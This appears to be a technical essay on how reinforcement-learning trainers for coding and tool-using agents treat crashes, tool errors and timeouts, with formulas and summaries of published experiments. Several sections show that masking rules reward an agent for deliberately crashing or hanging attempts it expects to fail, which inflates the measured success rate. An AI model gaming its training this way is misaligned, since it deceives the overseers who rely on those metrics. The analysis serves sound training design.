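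Leaving episodes out introduces the term ∇D because completion, unlike a baseline, may depend on what the agent does in the episode. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *MRC-MMAgent*, make the same argument about another kind of mask, which keeps only the parts of an episode that a rule marks as responsible for the outcome. When they trained with such a mask, the reward fell substantially and the agent made fewer tool calls than with full episodes in the loss.

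In *When to Stop Penalizing Actions?*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) study robots that drop an object and then spend the rest of a failed episode trying to pick it up. They show that masking the end of such an episode leaves the expected update unchanged if the decision to mask uses only what has happened so far and later actions make no expected difference, for instance because failure is already certain. A trainer that scores crashes as failures can therefore mask whatever the agent writes after its sandbox has died for good without changing the expected update. Masking the whole episode removes early actions because of a later event, and Zhao and colleagues find that masks chosen with this kind of hindsight can shift the expected update.

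If D doesn't depend on the policy, ∇D is zero and b drops out, so every rule gives a gradient in the same direction. This is the case when an outage stops sandboxes from starting.

The formula also applies to faults that hit each tool call at random. If an extra call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending the episode, it multiplies both N and D by 0.999. N/D stays the same, so dropping failed episodes does not discourage the call, while scoring them zero discourages it slightly. Scoring them and then masking them discourages it 1 − D times as much as zero scoring does.

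### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out two features of real groups, the first of which is their small size. In a group of K attempts, the mean that the trainer subtracts from each attempt's reward includes that reward. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) proves that, without faults, this only multiplies the expected update by 1 − 1/K. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) find the same factor when comparing the group mean with a baseline computed from the other attempts alone. The argument also applies to the rules that score every episode.

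Dropping is more sensitive to group size, because a group with fewer than two surviving episodes leaves nothing to compare. If only 20% of episodes complete, about half of all groups of eight will have fewer than two survivors (0.8⁸ + 8 × 0.2 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.50). The survivors' rewards must also differ, because a group with equal rewards has no effect on training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, describes a run that stalled in this way. Many good attempts hit the length cap, a setting masked all of them, and the reward curve went flat although nothing in the loss explained why. The remedy was to raise the cap.

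*Dropout-GRPO* also omits the division by the standard deviation, because it biases the update towards tasks whose rewards vary little. This bias also magnifies isolated faults. Suppose that on an easy task, seven episodes pass and one crashes and scores zero. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the crashed episode gets an advantage of about −2.65 and each pass only +0.38. The crash therefore counts against the agent's text about seven times as strongly as any one pass counts in its favour.

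### When running the tests is risky

The rules can reward different behaviours in the same situation. In the earlier example, the agent can run the test suite before it submits a patch. Suppose now that running the suite kills the sandbox in 30% of episodes, and the agent succeeds in 80% of the others. If it skips the tests, nothing crashes and it succeeds 60% of the time.

With p as the probability of running the tests,

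N = 0.56p + 0.6(1 − p) and D = 0.7p + (1 − p).

Increasing p changes N at a rate of −0.04 and D at a rate of −0.3, so the expected update pushes p in the direction of

−0.04 + 0.3b.

Training favours running the tests if b is above about 0.13. Zero scoring sets b to 0, so it favours skipping them. Under that rule, running the tests earns 0.56 on average and skipping them earns 0.60. At p = 0.5, N is 0.58 and N/D is about 0.68. The push towards running the tests is then +0.134 if the trainer scores the faults and then masks them, and +0.165 if it drops them. Dropping compares the 80% success rate with tests to the 60% rate without them, and ignores the crashes.

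Penalizing crashes lowers the expected reward for testing further, and can teach the agent to skip tests even when they raise its overall success rate. Suppose tests raised success to 90% in episodes without a crash. If crashes scored zero, the expected reward would be 0.63 with tests and 0.60 without. If each crash scored −0.2, the expected reward with tests would fall to 0.57, and the agent would learn to skip them.

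If users' machines will crash as often as the training cluster, scoring crashes as zero is right, at least for an agent that gets one attempt. If the crashes are peculiar to the cluster, dropping the crashed episodes seems right, provided that good and bad patches are equally likely to crash. The logs would look the same if every crash came from a bad patch, for example because its code fills the memory. Running the tests would then succeed only 56% of the time even with unlimited memory, since the 30% of episodes that crashed would have failed anyway. Dropping those episodes would still give an estimate of 80%, and the agent would learn the worse habit.

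### Crashing instead of failing

An agent that can influence when crashes happen can exploit this gap. Suppose it solves 30% of its attempts at a task and can tell before the end of an attempt when it is going to fail. It then crashes 90% of the failing attempts, perhaps by starting a command that never returns. Of every 100 attempts, 30 succeed, 63 crash and 7 finish as ordinary failures. The success rate among completed episodes is 30/37, or about 81%, although the agent still solves only 30% of its attempts.

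Let q be the share of foreseen failures that the agent turns into crashes. N stays at 0.3 and D is 1 − 0.7q, so the expected push on q is 0.7b. Scoring crashes as zero gives the agent no incentive either way, because a crash and a failure get the same reward, and any penalty makes crashing worse than failing. If the trainer scores the faults and then masks them, the push is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 at every q. If it drops them, the push starts at 0.21 and grows to 0.57 by the time q reaches 0.9, because each dropped failure raises the average that the remaining episodes are compared with.

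Training never directly reinforces the crash, since the crashed episode isn't in the loss. It does make the text that leads to an ordinary failure less likely, which shifts probability to the other things the model might have written at that point, including both better attempts and commands that hang. If hanging commands are very rare at first, they can be slow to become more likely, and better attempts may well gain probability faster.

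The agent does not need perfect foresight either. Suppose poor judgement leads it to also crash 30% of the attempts that would have succeeded. True success falls from 30% to 21%, but the completed episodes now consist of 21 successes and 7 failures per 100 attempts, a success rate of 75%. Dropping still favours this policy over the honest one, whose rate is 30%, and so does masking after scoring. A team that tracked only the success rate of completed episodes would see it rise while the agent got worse. The completion rate, which falls from 100% to 28%, would reveal the problem.

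If crashes are unrelated to how an attempt is going, N and D shrink by the same factor and N/D doesn't change. So dropping crashed attempts rewards crashing only if the agent can tell good attempts from bad ones while they are still running.

### Hard tasks and shared baselines

Ending an episode with a fault is worth the baseline b, so the agent gains by crashing when its chance of success from that point on is below b. Sometimes an agent can predict failure from the task description alone. Whether it then gains by crashing immediately depends on which episodes share a baseline.

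Suppose a batch is split evenly between an easy task, which the agent solves 90% of the time, and a hard one, which it solves 10% of the time. If the trainer drops episodes that end in a fault and subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch, the baseline b is 0.5 for both tasks. A real attempt at the hard task then has an average advantage of 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, while a crashed episode is dropped and contributes zero. The agent therefore does better by crashing before attempting the hard task. If it crashes on every hard task, the success rate of completed episodes rises from 50% to 90%.

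If b is the mean reward for each task separately, it is 0.1 on the hard task, which equals the agent's chance of solving it. Honest attempts then have an average advantage of zero, so the agent gains nothing by crashing immediately. If the trainer counts crashed attempts as zeros in the mean before masking them, b falls below 0.1 and honest attempts have a slightly positive average advantage.

Trainers use both shared and per-group baselines. In *REINFORCE++*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) normalize advantages over the whole batch, which lets them train with a single attempt per task. Their variant for complex tasks first subtracts each group's mean. They recommend it for multi-turn tool use because, they say, it copes better with the many uninformative episodes. It should also remove the incentive to crash on hard tasks. A shared baseline doesn't create that incentive if the trainer scores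 faults as zero and keeps them in the loss. In the example, a crash would then have an advantage of −0.5, lower than that of an honest attempt.

If the baseline is a mean per task, the agent in the previous example still has an incentive to crash, because during an attempt it gets information that the mean doesn't reflect. A critic that predicts the success rate of completed episodes from the full history can remove this incentive. Its prediction falls to zero once failure is certain, so finishing the attempt has an advantage of zero, the same as crashing. This requires the critic to detect a failing attempt at least as early as the agent does.

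### Restarting the episode

Rerunning a faulted episode seems fairer than dropping it, because every task gets its full number of attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this policy for cases where an inference machine fails during an attempt. The system restarts the attempt from the original prompt, and the partial work is lost.

Restarting until an attempt completes draws episodes from the same distribution as dropping the faulted ones. The expected update again points in the direction of ∇(N/D), and the only difference is that restarts replace the group's missing episodes. The agent that crashes episodes when it foresees failure would thus get another attempt after each crash. It would need about 2.7 attempts per completed episode (1/0.37), and its recorded success rate would be 81%.

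*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) calls restarting "mathematically incorrect" because shorter responses are more likely to survive an interruption. For example, suppose each tool call has a 1% chance of ending the episode, and the agent chooses equally often between a plan with 47 calls and one with 83. The shorter plan completes about 62% of the time and the longer one 43%, so the shorter plan makes up 59% of completed episodes.

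The baseline determines whether this skewed sample also teaches the model to write less. If both plans succeed equally often once they complete, N/D is the same for both, and subtracting the mean reward of the completed episodes cancels the skew on average. Without a baseline, the expected update would follow ∇N, which favours the shorter plan.

The skew is worse when episode length is correlated with outcome. Suppose one method succeeds quickly half the time and otherwise gets stuck in a long failure, and interruptions remove half of these long failures. Its success rate among completed episodes is 0.5/0.75, or 67%, so it wrongly looks better than a method that is always quick and succeeds 60% of the time. Restarting therefore favours methods whose failures take a long time, even when the interruptions are random.

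### Resuming and retrying a single call

DeepSeek avoids restarts by saving every token as the model generates it. After an interruption, the model continues from the saved tokens, so the finished response has the same distribution as an uninterrupted one. DeepSeek notes that regenerating the response with the same random seed would also be correct if inference were fully deterministic, but would waste computation.

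Resuming is faster than restarting, as well as more accurate. *RLBoost* (2025) describes a test in which three of six generating machines disappeared at once. Moving the partial responses to other machines added 33% less delay than restarting them when the loss came 100 seconds into a training step, and 76% less when it came after 200 seconds.

With an agent, the sandbox has to be in the right state too. Rerunning the earlier commands would be risky because some, such as appending a line to a file, have a different effect the second time. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a log of every command and its result for each sandbox. When a training job resumes after an interruption, the system keeps the sandbox and returns the recorded results for commands that have already run.

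For a failed tool call, the smallest repair is to have the harness repeat the call before the model sees any error. This differs from a restart in what the system draws again. A restart replaces the agent's own choices and so selects for choices that tend to survive. Repeating the call keeps everything the agent has written and only replaces the environment's reply:

P(o | h, a) becomes P(o | h, a, no fault).

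If a fault doesn't depend on what the tool would have replied, retrying the call produces an episode that follows the same distribution as if the fault had never existed. Retrying is also quick when faults are independent of each other, because a call that fails 1% of the time fails three times in a row only once in a million.

Retrying a tool call doesn't help when the agent caused the fault. A command with an infinite loop will time out on every try, so the harness needs to limit retries and then show the agent the error. The first try may also have taken effect before the connection broke, in which case the second may create a duplicate record or fail because the file it was supposed to move is already gone. Retrying slow calls also selects for quick replies, just as restarting episodes selects for short ones.

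Silent retries also hide the error from the agent during training, so it can't learn to handle it. If users' tools will fail in the same way and their software won't retry, the agent should see the failure and practise responding to it.

### Time limits and truncation

Reinforcement learning researchers dealt with a similar problem long before language-model agents existed. A simulated robot could walk forever, but training has to stop it eventually. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a widely used programming interface for training environments, distinguishes two kinds of ending. Termination happens when the agent reaches a state that ends the episode, for example by completing or failing the task. Truncation is a cut-off from outside, when time runs out on an episode that could have continued.

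After termination, the algorithm sets the value of what follows to zero because no more reward can be earned, whereas after truncation it bootstraps from an estimate of the reward still to come. In an example from Towers and colleagues, a racing car trained with the end of the last lap treated as termination may cross the finishing line in a way that would lead to a crash just beyond it. If the end is treated as truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued.

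Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, write the learning target for the value of a state as

y = r, if the environment ended the episode,

y = r + γ · V̂(s′), otherwise, including at a time limit.

Here r is the reward of the last step, s′ the state it led to, γ the discount on future rewards and V̂ the learned estimate. They argue for bootstrapping whenever an episode ends early for a reason that isn't part of the environment, so their rule is also relevant to crashes.

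They tested it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method with a critic. A simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. On both the hopping robot and a two-legged walker, bootstrapping at the time limit clearly outperformed the standard method. The difference was even larger in a task where a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000.

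Pardo and colleagues also tested algorithms that store old experience and learn from it again. In earlier work, a larger store had made learning much worse on a simple grid task. They reproduced this result, but when they added bootstrapping at the 200-step limit, the size of the store made almost no difference. They explain that the states in which time runs out change as the agent improves, so old records of time-outs become misleading if the algorithm treats them as real endings.

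Time limits can also be part of the task, in which case bootstrapping is wrong. Pardo and colleagues instead tell the agent how much time remains. In one of their examples, the agent can wait without penalty or jump once, which gives a reward of 1 but leads to a state with a penalty of 1 at every later step. The best plan is to wait and jump at the last moment, which an agent can't learn without knowing the time left. In another example, a driver stuck behind a queue of cars can wait or make a risky attempt to overtake. The agent that was told the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to that time and the distance to the exit.

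If a coding agent's time limit will also apply in deployment, the agent needs to know how much time remains and should be penalized for running out.

The two kinds of ending also need separate flags in the code. Zehnder (2026), in *rl-triton*, a software library for these calculations, computes the surprise at each step as

δₜ = rₜ + γ(1 − dₜ)V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

where dₜ is 1 only if the task itself has ended. Training programs often store episodes one after another, so the next value in memory after a truncated step belongs to a different episode. Zehnder therefore requires the calling program to supply the value of the state in which the cut-off happened. Without this, a crash in one task would get its value from the opening of the next.

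### What a lost episode would have been worth

Applied to a crashed language-model agent, bootstrapping means replacing the missing reward with the critic's estimate of what the agent would have earned. Suppose that at history h the agent's expected reward is V(h) if nothing breaks, and that an exogenous fault strikes with probability f. The trainer credits a faulted episode with V̂(h). On average the agent then receives

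(1 − f) · V(h) + f · V̂(h) = V(h) + f · (V̂(h) − V(h)).

If the estimate is accurate, the second term is zero and f no longer matters, so the agent has no reason to avoid or cause the fault. Similarly, if Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot were credited with the full value of its trip whenever someone carried it in from the rain, it would have no reason to avoid or seek being carried in, and it would keep fetching boxes. In the test-suite example, if crashes are equally likely for good and bad patches, testing is now worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.8, the same as on machines that never crash, while skipping is worth 0.6. In the terms of Modified-Action MDPs, the trainer evaluates the agent as if nothing could modify its actions.

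Crediting every fault with the same number v sets b = v in the common formula. An estimate that depends on the history is better because it can be high for a promising attempt and low for a hopeless one. If an agent crashes when it correctly expects to fail, an accurate critic estimates a return of zero, so the agent gets the same credit as if it had finished.

Errors in the critic encourage faults where V̂ is too high and discourage them where it is too low. Suppose the critic's estimate depends only on the task's difficulty, so every crash is credited with 0.3. The agent that crashes 90% of the episodes it expects to fail then crashes 63% of all episodes, and its average reward is 0.3 + 0.63 × 0.3, or about 0.49. Its measured reward has risen by more than half, but its true success rate is still 30%. A more accurate critic is harder to exploit, but training will still favour any behaviour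 that raises V̂ just before a crash in an episode that would otherwise fail.

A critic's value estimates are too low if it has learned from time-outs that counted as failures. *Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes this truncation bias in robots that keep trying until they succeed or run out of time. Recorded data often don't show whether an unsuccessful attempt would have succeeded with more time, so the usual estimates understate how good the policy is. The paper's method first estimates the value of states in successful episodes, then gives credit to timed-out attempts that reached similar states.

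In the test-suite example, such a bias can correct itself. A critic trained with crashes counted as zero values an attempt with the tests at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 instead of 0.8. If the trainer credits crashed episodes with this estimate, testing is worth 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.56, or about 0.73. The agent already prefers testing to skipping, though by less than it should. If the critic then learns from these corrected rewards, its estimate rises to 0.73, then 0.78, and approaches 0.8. The critic's own targets should therefore use bootstrapping too.

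An accurate estimate can also leave the agent unpenalized for faults it causes. Suppose an agent has a good patch but then runs a command that exhausts the memory. If the trainer credits it with the value of the patch just before that command, the mistake does not reduce its return. Bootstrapping therefore suits only faults that the designers have decided the agent should ignore.

### Training without a critic

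Group-relative methods have no V̂(h) to replace the missing reward. They learn from complete returns, as Pardo and colleagues note about REINFORCE, and an episode cut short by a fault doesn't have one.

The group's mean reward estimates the value of the task at the start, before the agent has done anything, so it doesn't reflect how an attempt was going when the fault occurred. Crediting a faulted episode with the mean of the completed episodes in its group gives it an advantage of zero and leaves the group's mean unchanged. The other episodes keep the advantages they would have had if the faulted episode had been dropped, so the expected update is the same as for dropping, and the agent has the same incentive to crash a failing attempt.

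Adding a critic is possible, but according to Venkatraman and colleagues, the field has moved towards methods without one because a separate value model is a burden to maintain and often performs worse when it fits poorly. They note that a bad critic used as a baseline makes the updates noisier without biasing them, whereas using a critic as a substitute for real rewards does introduce bias. They advise against relying on that substitution for language models, and their own experiments use complete rewards throughout.

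That advice concerns bootstrapping at every step. A trainer could instead use the critic's estimate only for faulted episodes and complete rewards for the rest, so that only the faulted episodes would be biased. If 5% of episodes are faulty, an error of 0.2 in the estimate changes the average reward by 0.01. But if the estimate is too high, the agent would still gain the full 0.2 by crashing, and if it learned to exploit this, the share of faulty episodes would rise above 5%.

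Without a critic to estimate the value of an interrupted attempt, the system has to let the attempt continue to find out its value. If it has saved the text and the state of the sandbox, it can restore both and let the agent finish, which gives a real reward instead of an estimate. This requires saving the state of every sandbox often enough that little work is lost when one fails.

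## Experiments with unreliable tools and tool errors

The predictions so far come from derivations and invented examples. Researchers can test them by deliberately breaking an agent's tools during training, or by changing how training uses the errors that already happen.

### Random tool failures in a travel-planning task

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulated tool failures in TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent plans a trip to fit a budget and other preferences. The agent looks up flights, hotels, restaurants and other details with six tools that query a local database, then writes an itinerary. During training, each tool call failed with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 10% across runs. A failed call returned a message that the tool "is not available", and the episode continued.

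The model had three billion parameters and had already learned to imitate about 1,200 successful demonstrations. Wu and colleagues trained it with GRPO on 1,000 tasks, with eight attempts in each group. An itinerary earned one point for passing all the commonsense checks, one for meeting all the user's requirements, and a third for doing both. They tested the model on 1,000 other tasks, with tools that always worked.

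Without injected failures, the model trained with this reward solved 48.2% of the test tasks. Failure rates of up to 5% during training made little difference. At 10%, learning was slower and more erratic, and the trained agent scored clearly lower on every measure, even though no tools failed during the test.

The successful demonstrations contain 9.2 calls on average. At that length, about 38% of episodes would have at least one failed call if 5% of calls failed (1 − 0.95^9.2), and about 62% would if 10% failed. Repeating a failed call works at least nine times in ten, but the agent has to discover this for itself, because the error message suggests that the tool is gone and the system prompt tells the agent to treat everything a tool returns as authoritative.

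Wu and colleagues think that frequent failures left too few successful episodes for the model to learn the harder constraints. That fits the theory, in which faults that the agent can't influence weaken the training signal. The agent may also have learned to make fewer tool calls, which would hurt it even when the tools work. Wu and colleagues report task scores and training curves but not how often the agent used its tools, so we can't tell. A habit of giving up after an error message can't explain the lower scores, because the test had no error messages.

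The task also gives an agent little reason to avoid its tools. An itinerary with invented details fails the commonsense checks and loses at least two of the three points. All six tools failed equally often, so the agent had no reliable one to switch to. An experiment on avoidance would need two tools that can do the same job, one of them unreliable in training, and a count of how often the agent uses each once both work.

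### Why errors that the agent can repair persist

All the tool failures in TravelPlanner came from outside the agent, but an agent that writes code also causes errors itself. *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied these errors in models that solve mathematics problems with Python. An attempt earned a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Among attempts with correct answers, the share of tool calls that failed fell at the start of ordinary GRPO training, then levelled off at around 15% for a model with 32 billion parameters and 10% for one with 14 billion.

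A small calculation shows why. Suppose the agent succeeds with probability s if its code runs, an error occurs with probability e, and after an error the agent succeeds only ρ times as often. The expected reward is

J = s(1 − e) + sρe = s(1 − (1 − ρ)e).

Making errors less likely raises J at a rate of s(1 − ρ), so an agent that repairs nearly all its errors gains little by preventing them. With s = 0.7 and ρ = 0.98, an error lowers J by only 0.014. Better recovery raises J at a rate of s·e, so the incentive to recover well grows as errors become more frequent.

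Shang and colleagues blame the reward for the fact that tool errors stop declining, since GRPO gives the failed calls in a correct attempt the same positive advantage as the rest of the attempt. On average, though, training does little to encourage or discourage errors that the agent can repair, which is enough to explain why they stop declining.

They decided against a penalty for failed calls because it might discourage exploration early in training and lead to reward hacking. Instead, they changed which successes the model learns from. The model makes 32 attempts at each problem, and the trainer uses 16 of them. It keeps a random half of the wrong attempts and half of the correct ones, favouring correct attempts with few failed calls and clean formatting. With equally good formatting, a correct attempt in which 10% of calls failed has five times the sampling weight of one in which 50%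 failed. The proportion of correct attempts stays about the same, and so do the advantages.

With this rule, failed calls in correct attempts kept declining for both models. The 14-billion-parameter model also gave shorter answers and scored consistently higher on problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, than the same model trained without the rule.

Preferring error-free successes could teach a model to avoid its tool, since an attempt with no calls has no failed calls. Shang and colleagues prevent this by setting the share of failed calls to one half for such attempts. The model could still lower its share by adding trivial calls that always work, or by writing simpler code. They compare only accuracy, answer length and the share of failed calls, so we can't tell from their results whether the model did either.

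### Rolling back failed calls

Resampling needs twice as many attempts per problem. Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, consider this too expensive, because generating attempts usually takes more than 80% of training time. Their method instead repairs each attempt as the model produces it:

1. When the agent's code fails, the system sets the step aside and shows the error to the model in a temporary copy of the history.
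2. The model explains the problem and writes new code. It has up to three tries.
3. Once the new code runs, the system compares it with the failed code. If the similarity score is at least 0.5, the mistake was probably a slip, so the system keeps the original reasoning and replaces only the code.
4. If the score is lower, the system replaces the reasoning as well, using what the model wrote after seeing the error.

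The episode then continues as if the code had worked at once, and the error never enters the loss.

CLEANER replaces the failed command itself, whereas a harness might retry the same call. Replacing it makes sense when the command caused the error. However, the model wrote the new code after seeing the error, and training reinforces that code as a response to a history with the error removed. Xu and colleagues recompute the code's probability under the cleaned history, but the code was still generated from the original one. The update is therefore no longer the exact policy gradient, and partly trains the model to imitate its own corrections.

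Xu and colleagues report that rollback increased a four-billion-parameter model's solve rate on the AIME by about six percentage points.

| Training | Learning rate | Rollback during the test | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.000002 | No | 66.7 | 59.4 |
| Ordinary | 0.000001 | No | 66.9 | 63.3 |
| With rollback | 0.000002 | Yes | 72.7 | 67.1 |
| With rollback | 0.000002 | No | 72.1 | 64.6 |

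The main comparison, between the first and third rows, favours CLEANER in two ways, because the ordinary model does better at the lower learning rate and because the rollback model can also undo its errors during the test. Comparing the second and fourth rows removes both advantages and leaves a gain of 5.2 points on the 2024 problems and 1.3 points on the 2025 problems. Each set has only 30 problems, so the smaller gain is weak evidence.

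In another experiment, Xu and colleagues switched rollback on after 200 steps of ordinary training, when an average episode contained 0.6 failed calls. Failed calls nearly disappeared, accuracy rose, and the total number of calls per episode fell. Rollback deletes failed calls from the record, so the total would fall even if the agent had not started avoiding Python.

They also tried to use the deleted errors by training the model to prefer the corrected call to the failed one in each repair, with a loss that covered only the text of the call. The model became slightly better at repairing code but no better at solving problems, and training later collapsed. Xu and colleagues suspect that many failed calls result from bad reasoning earlier on, and that penalizing the call alone may discourage complex code. If so, penalties for errors can make the agent avoid the tool for hard tasks while still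 using it for easy ones.

### Removing the signal after a fatal error

The agent in *OpenSearch-VL* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) answers questions about images by searching the web and by cropping, sharpening or reading the images. The paper treats an episode as fatal, or beyond repair, after three tool errors in a row, including timeouts and malformed calls. Any step without an error resets the count.

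A fatal episode that ends without an answer earns nothing for accuracy, but it can earn up to 0.2 out of 1 for the quality of its search queries before the failure, which another language model scores. The trainer includes this reward in the group's mean and standard deviation. It then removes the text from the failure onwards from the loss, and changes the advantage of the remaining text to

Â = max(r̃, 0),

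where r̃ is the usual group-relative advantage. Training can therefore reinforce what the agent did before the failure, but never penalizes it. The main text of the paper starts the mask at the first of the three errors and the appendix at the third. With the later start, training can reinforce the first two failed calls.

Chen and colleagues compared several treatments of fatal episodes in a model with eight billion parameters. The table shows average accuracy on three benchmarks.

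| Treatment of fatal episodes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 64.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 67.6 |
| Whole episode left out of the loss | 67.7 |
| Only the text after the failure left out | 69.1 |
| The same, with no penalty for the text before it | 71.8 |

The last result is hard to explain. Chen and colleagues counted 47,978 fatal episodes in 10,000 groups of 16, about 30% of all episodes. Their rule set the advantage of 91.8% of these to zero, which in effect left them out of the loss. If both methods compute the group's statistics in the same way, the full rule differs from leaving out whole episodes only in the other 8.2% of fatal episodes, or about 2.5% of all episodes. So few episodes seem unlikely to account for a difference of 4.1 points. Chen and colleagues say that repeating their large evaluations to get error bars would have been too expensive, so part of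 the difference may be due to chance.

Agents trained with the full rule also took more turns per episode than those trained in the usual way. Removing penalties that discourage tool use may not fully explain this, because leaving out whole fatal episodes also removes the penalties, yet agents trained that way took fewer turns than those trained with the full rule. Turn counts also don't distinguish useful searches from failed or repeated calls. Some errors come from web service failures that the agent doesn't cause, and others from malformed calls that it writes.

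As with masked crashes, an agent that expects to fail can gain by making three bad calls in a row. If agents learned to do this, the share of fatal episodes would rise during training, but Chen and colleagues include only turns and accuracy in their training curves.

The reward is also multiplied by the share of well-formed steps, and a step with a tool error doesn't count as well-formed. If one step in ten fails, an otherwise perfect episode earns 0.9. Because the penalty depends only on this share, it doesn't discourage tool use in general, but it gives the agent a reason to prefer tools that rarely fail.

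### Recovery from errors as a learned skill

Removing errors from training hurts an agent more if it will meet similar errors later, and Python exceptions and web timeouts also occur when people use the agent.

In the formula above, the incentive to recover well is s·e, which falls to zero if the trainer removes every error. The model may still know how to debug from earlier training, but its rewards no longer depend on that skill. Because of this risk, Xu and colleagues left 30% of episodes uncleaned when they trained a seven-billion-parameter model. They did not do this for the smaller model, yet turning rollback off during testing lowered its scores by only 0.6 and 2.5 points on the two AIME sets. Either it could still repair its errors or it made few of them.

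Shang and colleagues' resampling leaves more room to practise recovering from errors, because correct attempts with errors remain in the data at a lower weight. In one episode in the paper, an algebra library raised an exception, and the trained model worked out the cause, rewrote the check and found the answer. OpenSearch-VL also keeps episodes with isolated errors. It removes only what follows three errors in a row, though a sensible agent might still switch to another tool at that point or answer from what it has already found.

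In *RS-Claw-Evolution*, Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026) train small agents to analyse satellite data with long chains of tools. They argue that agents trained only on error-free demonstrations fail when a real tool breaks, so their demonstrations include failed steps, the error messages and the repairs. They exclude the failed steps from the loss but keep the repairs, so the model learns to respond to errors without learning to make them. Their four-billion-parameter agent scored 65.9% on a benchmark of satellite-data tasks, against 43.8% for a model eight times its size without this training. That gain reflects the whole training programme, not just the error demonstrations.

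The clearest test of recovery would reverse the TravelPlanner experiment. Researchers would train one agent with errors in its history and another without, then make the same share of calls fail for both during testing. Because the researchers would set the failure rate, an agent couldn't do well merely by making fewer mistakes of its own.

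## Experiments comparing masked and scored timeouts

An episode can also end because the agent reaches a limit on time, turns or text length before submitting an answer, even though nothing has broken. The trainer then has to decide whether to score the unfinished attempt or mask it. Several teams have trained models both ways, and their results disagree.

### Overlong filtering in DAPO

The masking rule comes from work on models that answer in one long response. *DAPO* (2025), a report from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used GRPO to train a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The default reward penalized any response that hit the length limit. According to the report, this can penalize sound reasoning merely for being long, which makes the reward noisy. Its remedy, overlong filtering, leaves these responses out of the loss. Adding it to plain GRPO raised accuracy on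 the 2024 AIME problems from 30% to 36%.

The project that introduced masking later restored some pressure to be brief by adding a length penalty. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls linearly to −1 at the limit of 20,480, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. Adding it raised accuracy from 38% to 41%.

### DeepSWE's compact filtering

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) extended the rule to a coding agent. Together AI and its partner Agentica trained the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on about 4,500 tasks from the R2E-Gym collection, using only reinforcement learning. Their version of the rule, compact filtering, masks every attempt that reaches the context limit, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout. Over 200 training steps, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, rose from 23% to 42%.

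That gain can't be attributed to masking alone, because Agentica's model card, *DeepSWE-Preview*, lists masking as one of seven changes to GRPO. The only comparison with and without masking used a smaller model with 14 billion parameters. In that comparison, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward, according to Together AI.

Together AI gives two reasons for the rule. The first is that an agent may write a correct patch early by chance, not notice, and keep editing random files until it runs out of steps. If the patch still passes the tests, a positive reward reinforces all of those steps. With masking, only deliberate submissions earn a reward, which should encourage the agent to test its work. But this only argues against rewarding unsubmitted patches, and scoring them as zero would prevent the same problem.

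The second reason is that masking discourages long deliberation within a step and encourages the agent to spread its reasoning over more steps. In the masked run, responses got shorter and the number of steps grew, but Together AI shows these curves only for that run, so the same might have happened without masking.

### SWE-Master's contrary result

*SWE-Master* reports the opposite. Its agent started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, was first trained on successful demonstrations, and solved 57.8% of SWE-bench Verified before reinforcement learning. Each attempt was limited to 90 minutes, 150 turns and 108,000 tokens. Early in training, about 20% of attempts hit a limit, often because the agent kept writing and revising tests instead of submitting. When the patches from these attempts were graded, 24.3% worked.

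With DeepSWE's masking rule, the reward declined continuously until training collapsed. The team then made the harness submit whatever patch existed when an attempt ran out of budget, and changed the reward to

R = r, if the agent submitted the patch itself,

R = 0.5 · r, if it ran out of time, turns or tokens,

where r is 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 otherwise. Attempts at a limit now stayed in the loss. The trainer continued to mask attempts that ended because of a container failure or server error.

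With this shaped reward, training was stable. The average reward rose from 0.35 and then levelled off. The number of turns grew gradually, and entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, declined steadily without collapsing. The finished agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified.

SWE-Master attributes the disagreement to different starting models and data. DeepSWE trained without demonstrations on the relatively simple R2E-Gym tasks, whereas SWE-Master's model had already learned to work through long and varied tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the projects also differed in other ways.

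| | DeepSWE | SWE-Master |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | None | Successful demonstrations |
| Attempts per task | 8 | 4 |
| Time limit | 20 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Alternative to masking | No masking, in a smaller model | Forced submission with half reward |

To test the explanation, someone would have to train both starting models on both sets of tasks, with and without masking.

### Does masking remove the pressure to finish?

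Because the agent decides when to submit, the common formula predicts that masking weakens its incentive to finish. Suppose the agent has a patch that is correct with probability q, and that its patch would be correct with probability q′ if it continued to the limit. The table shows the value of each choice. It values a masked attempt at the baseline N, which is the average reward when unfinished attempts count as zero.

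| Rule | Submit now | Run out of budget |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero | q | 0 |
| Score zero, then mask | q | N |
| Shaped reward | q | 0.5 · q′ |

If N is about 0.35, as at the start of SWE-Master's training, the masked agent gains by running out of budget whenever its patch has less than a 35% chance of being correct. Masking in effect gives every unfinished attempt a credit of about 0.35, which isn't far from the share of those attempts that already contained a working patch (24.3%). But a hopeless attempt gets the same credit as one that only needs to be submitted.

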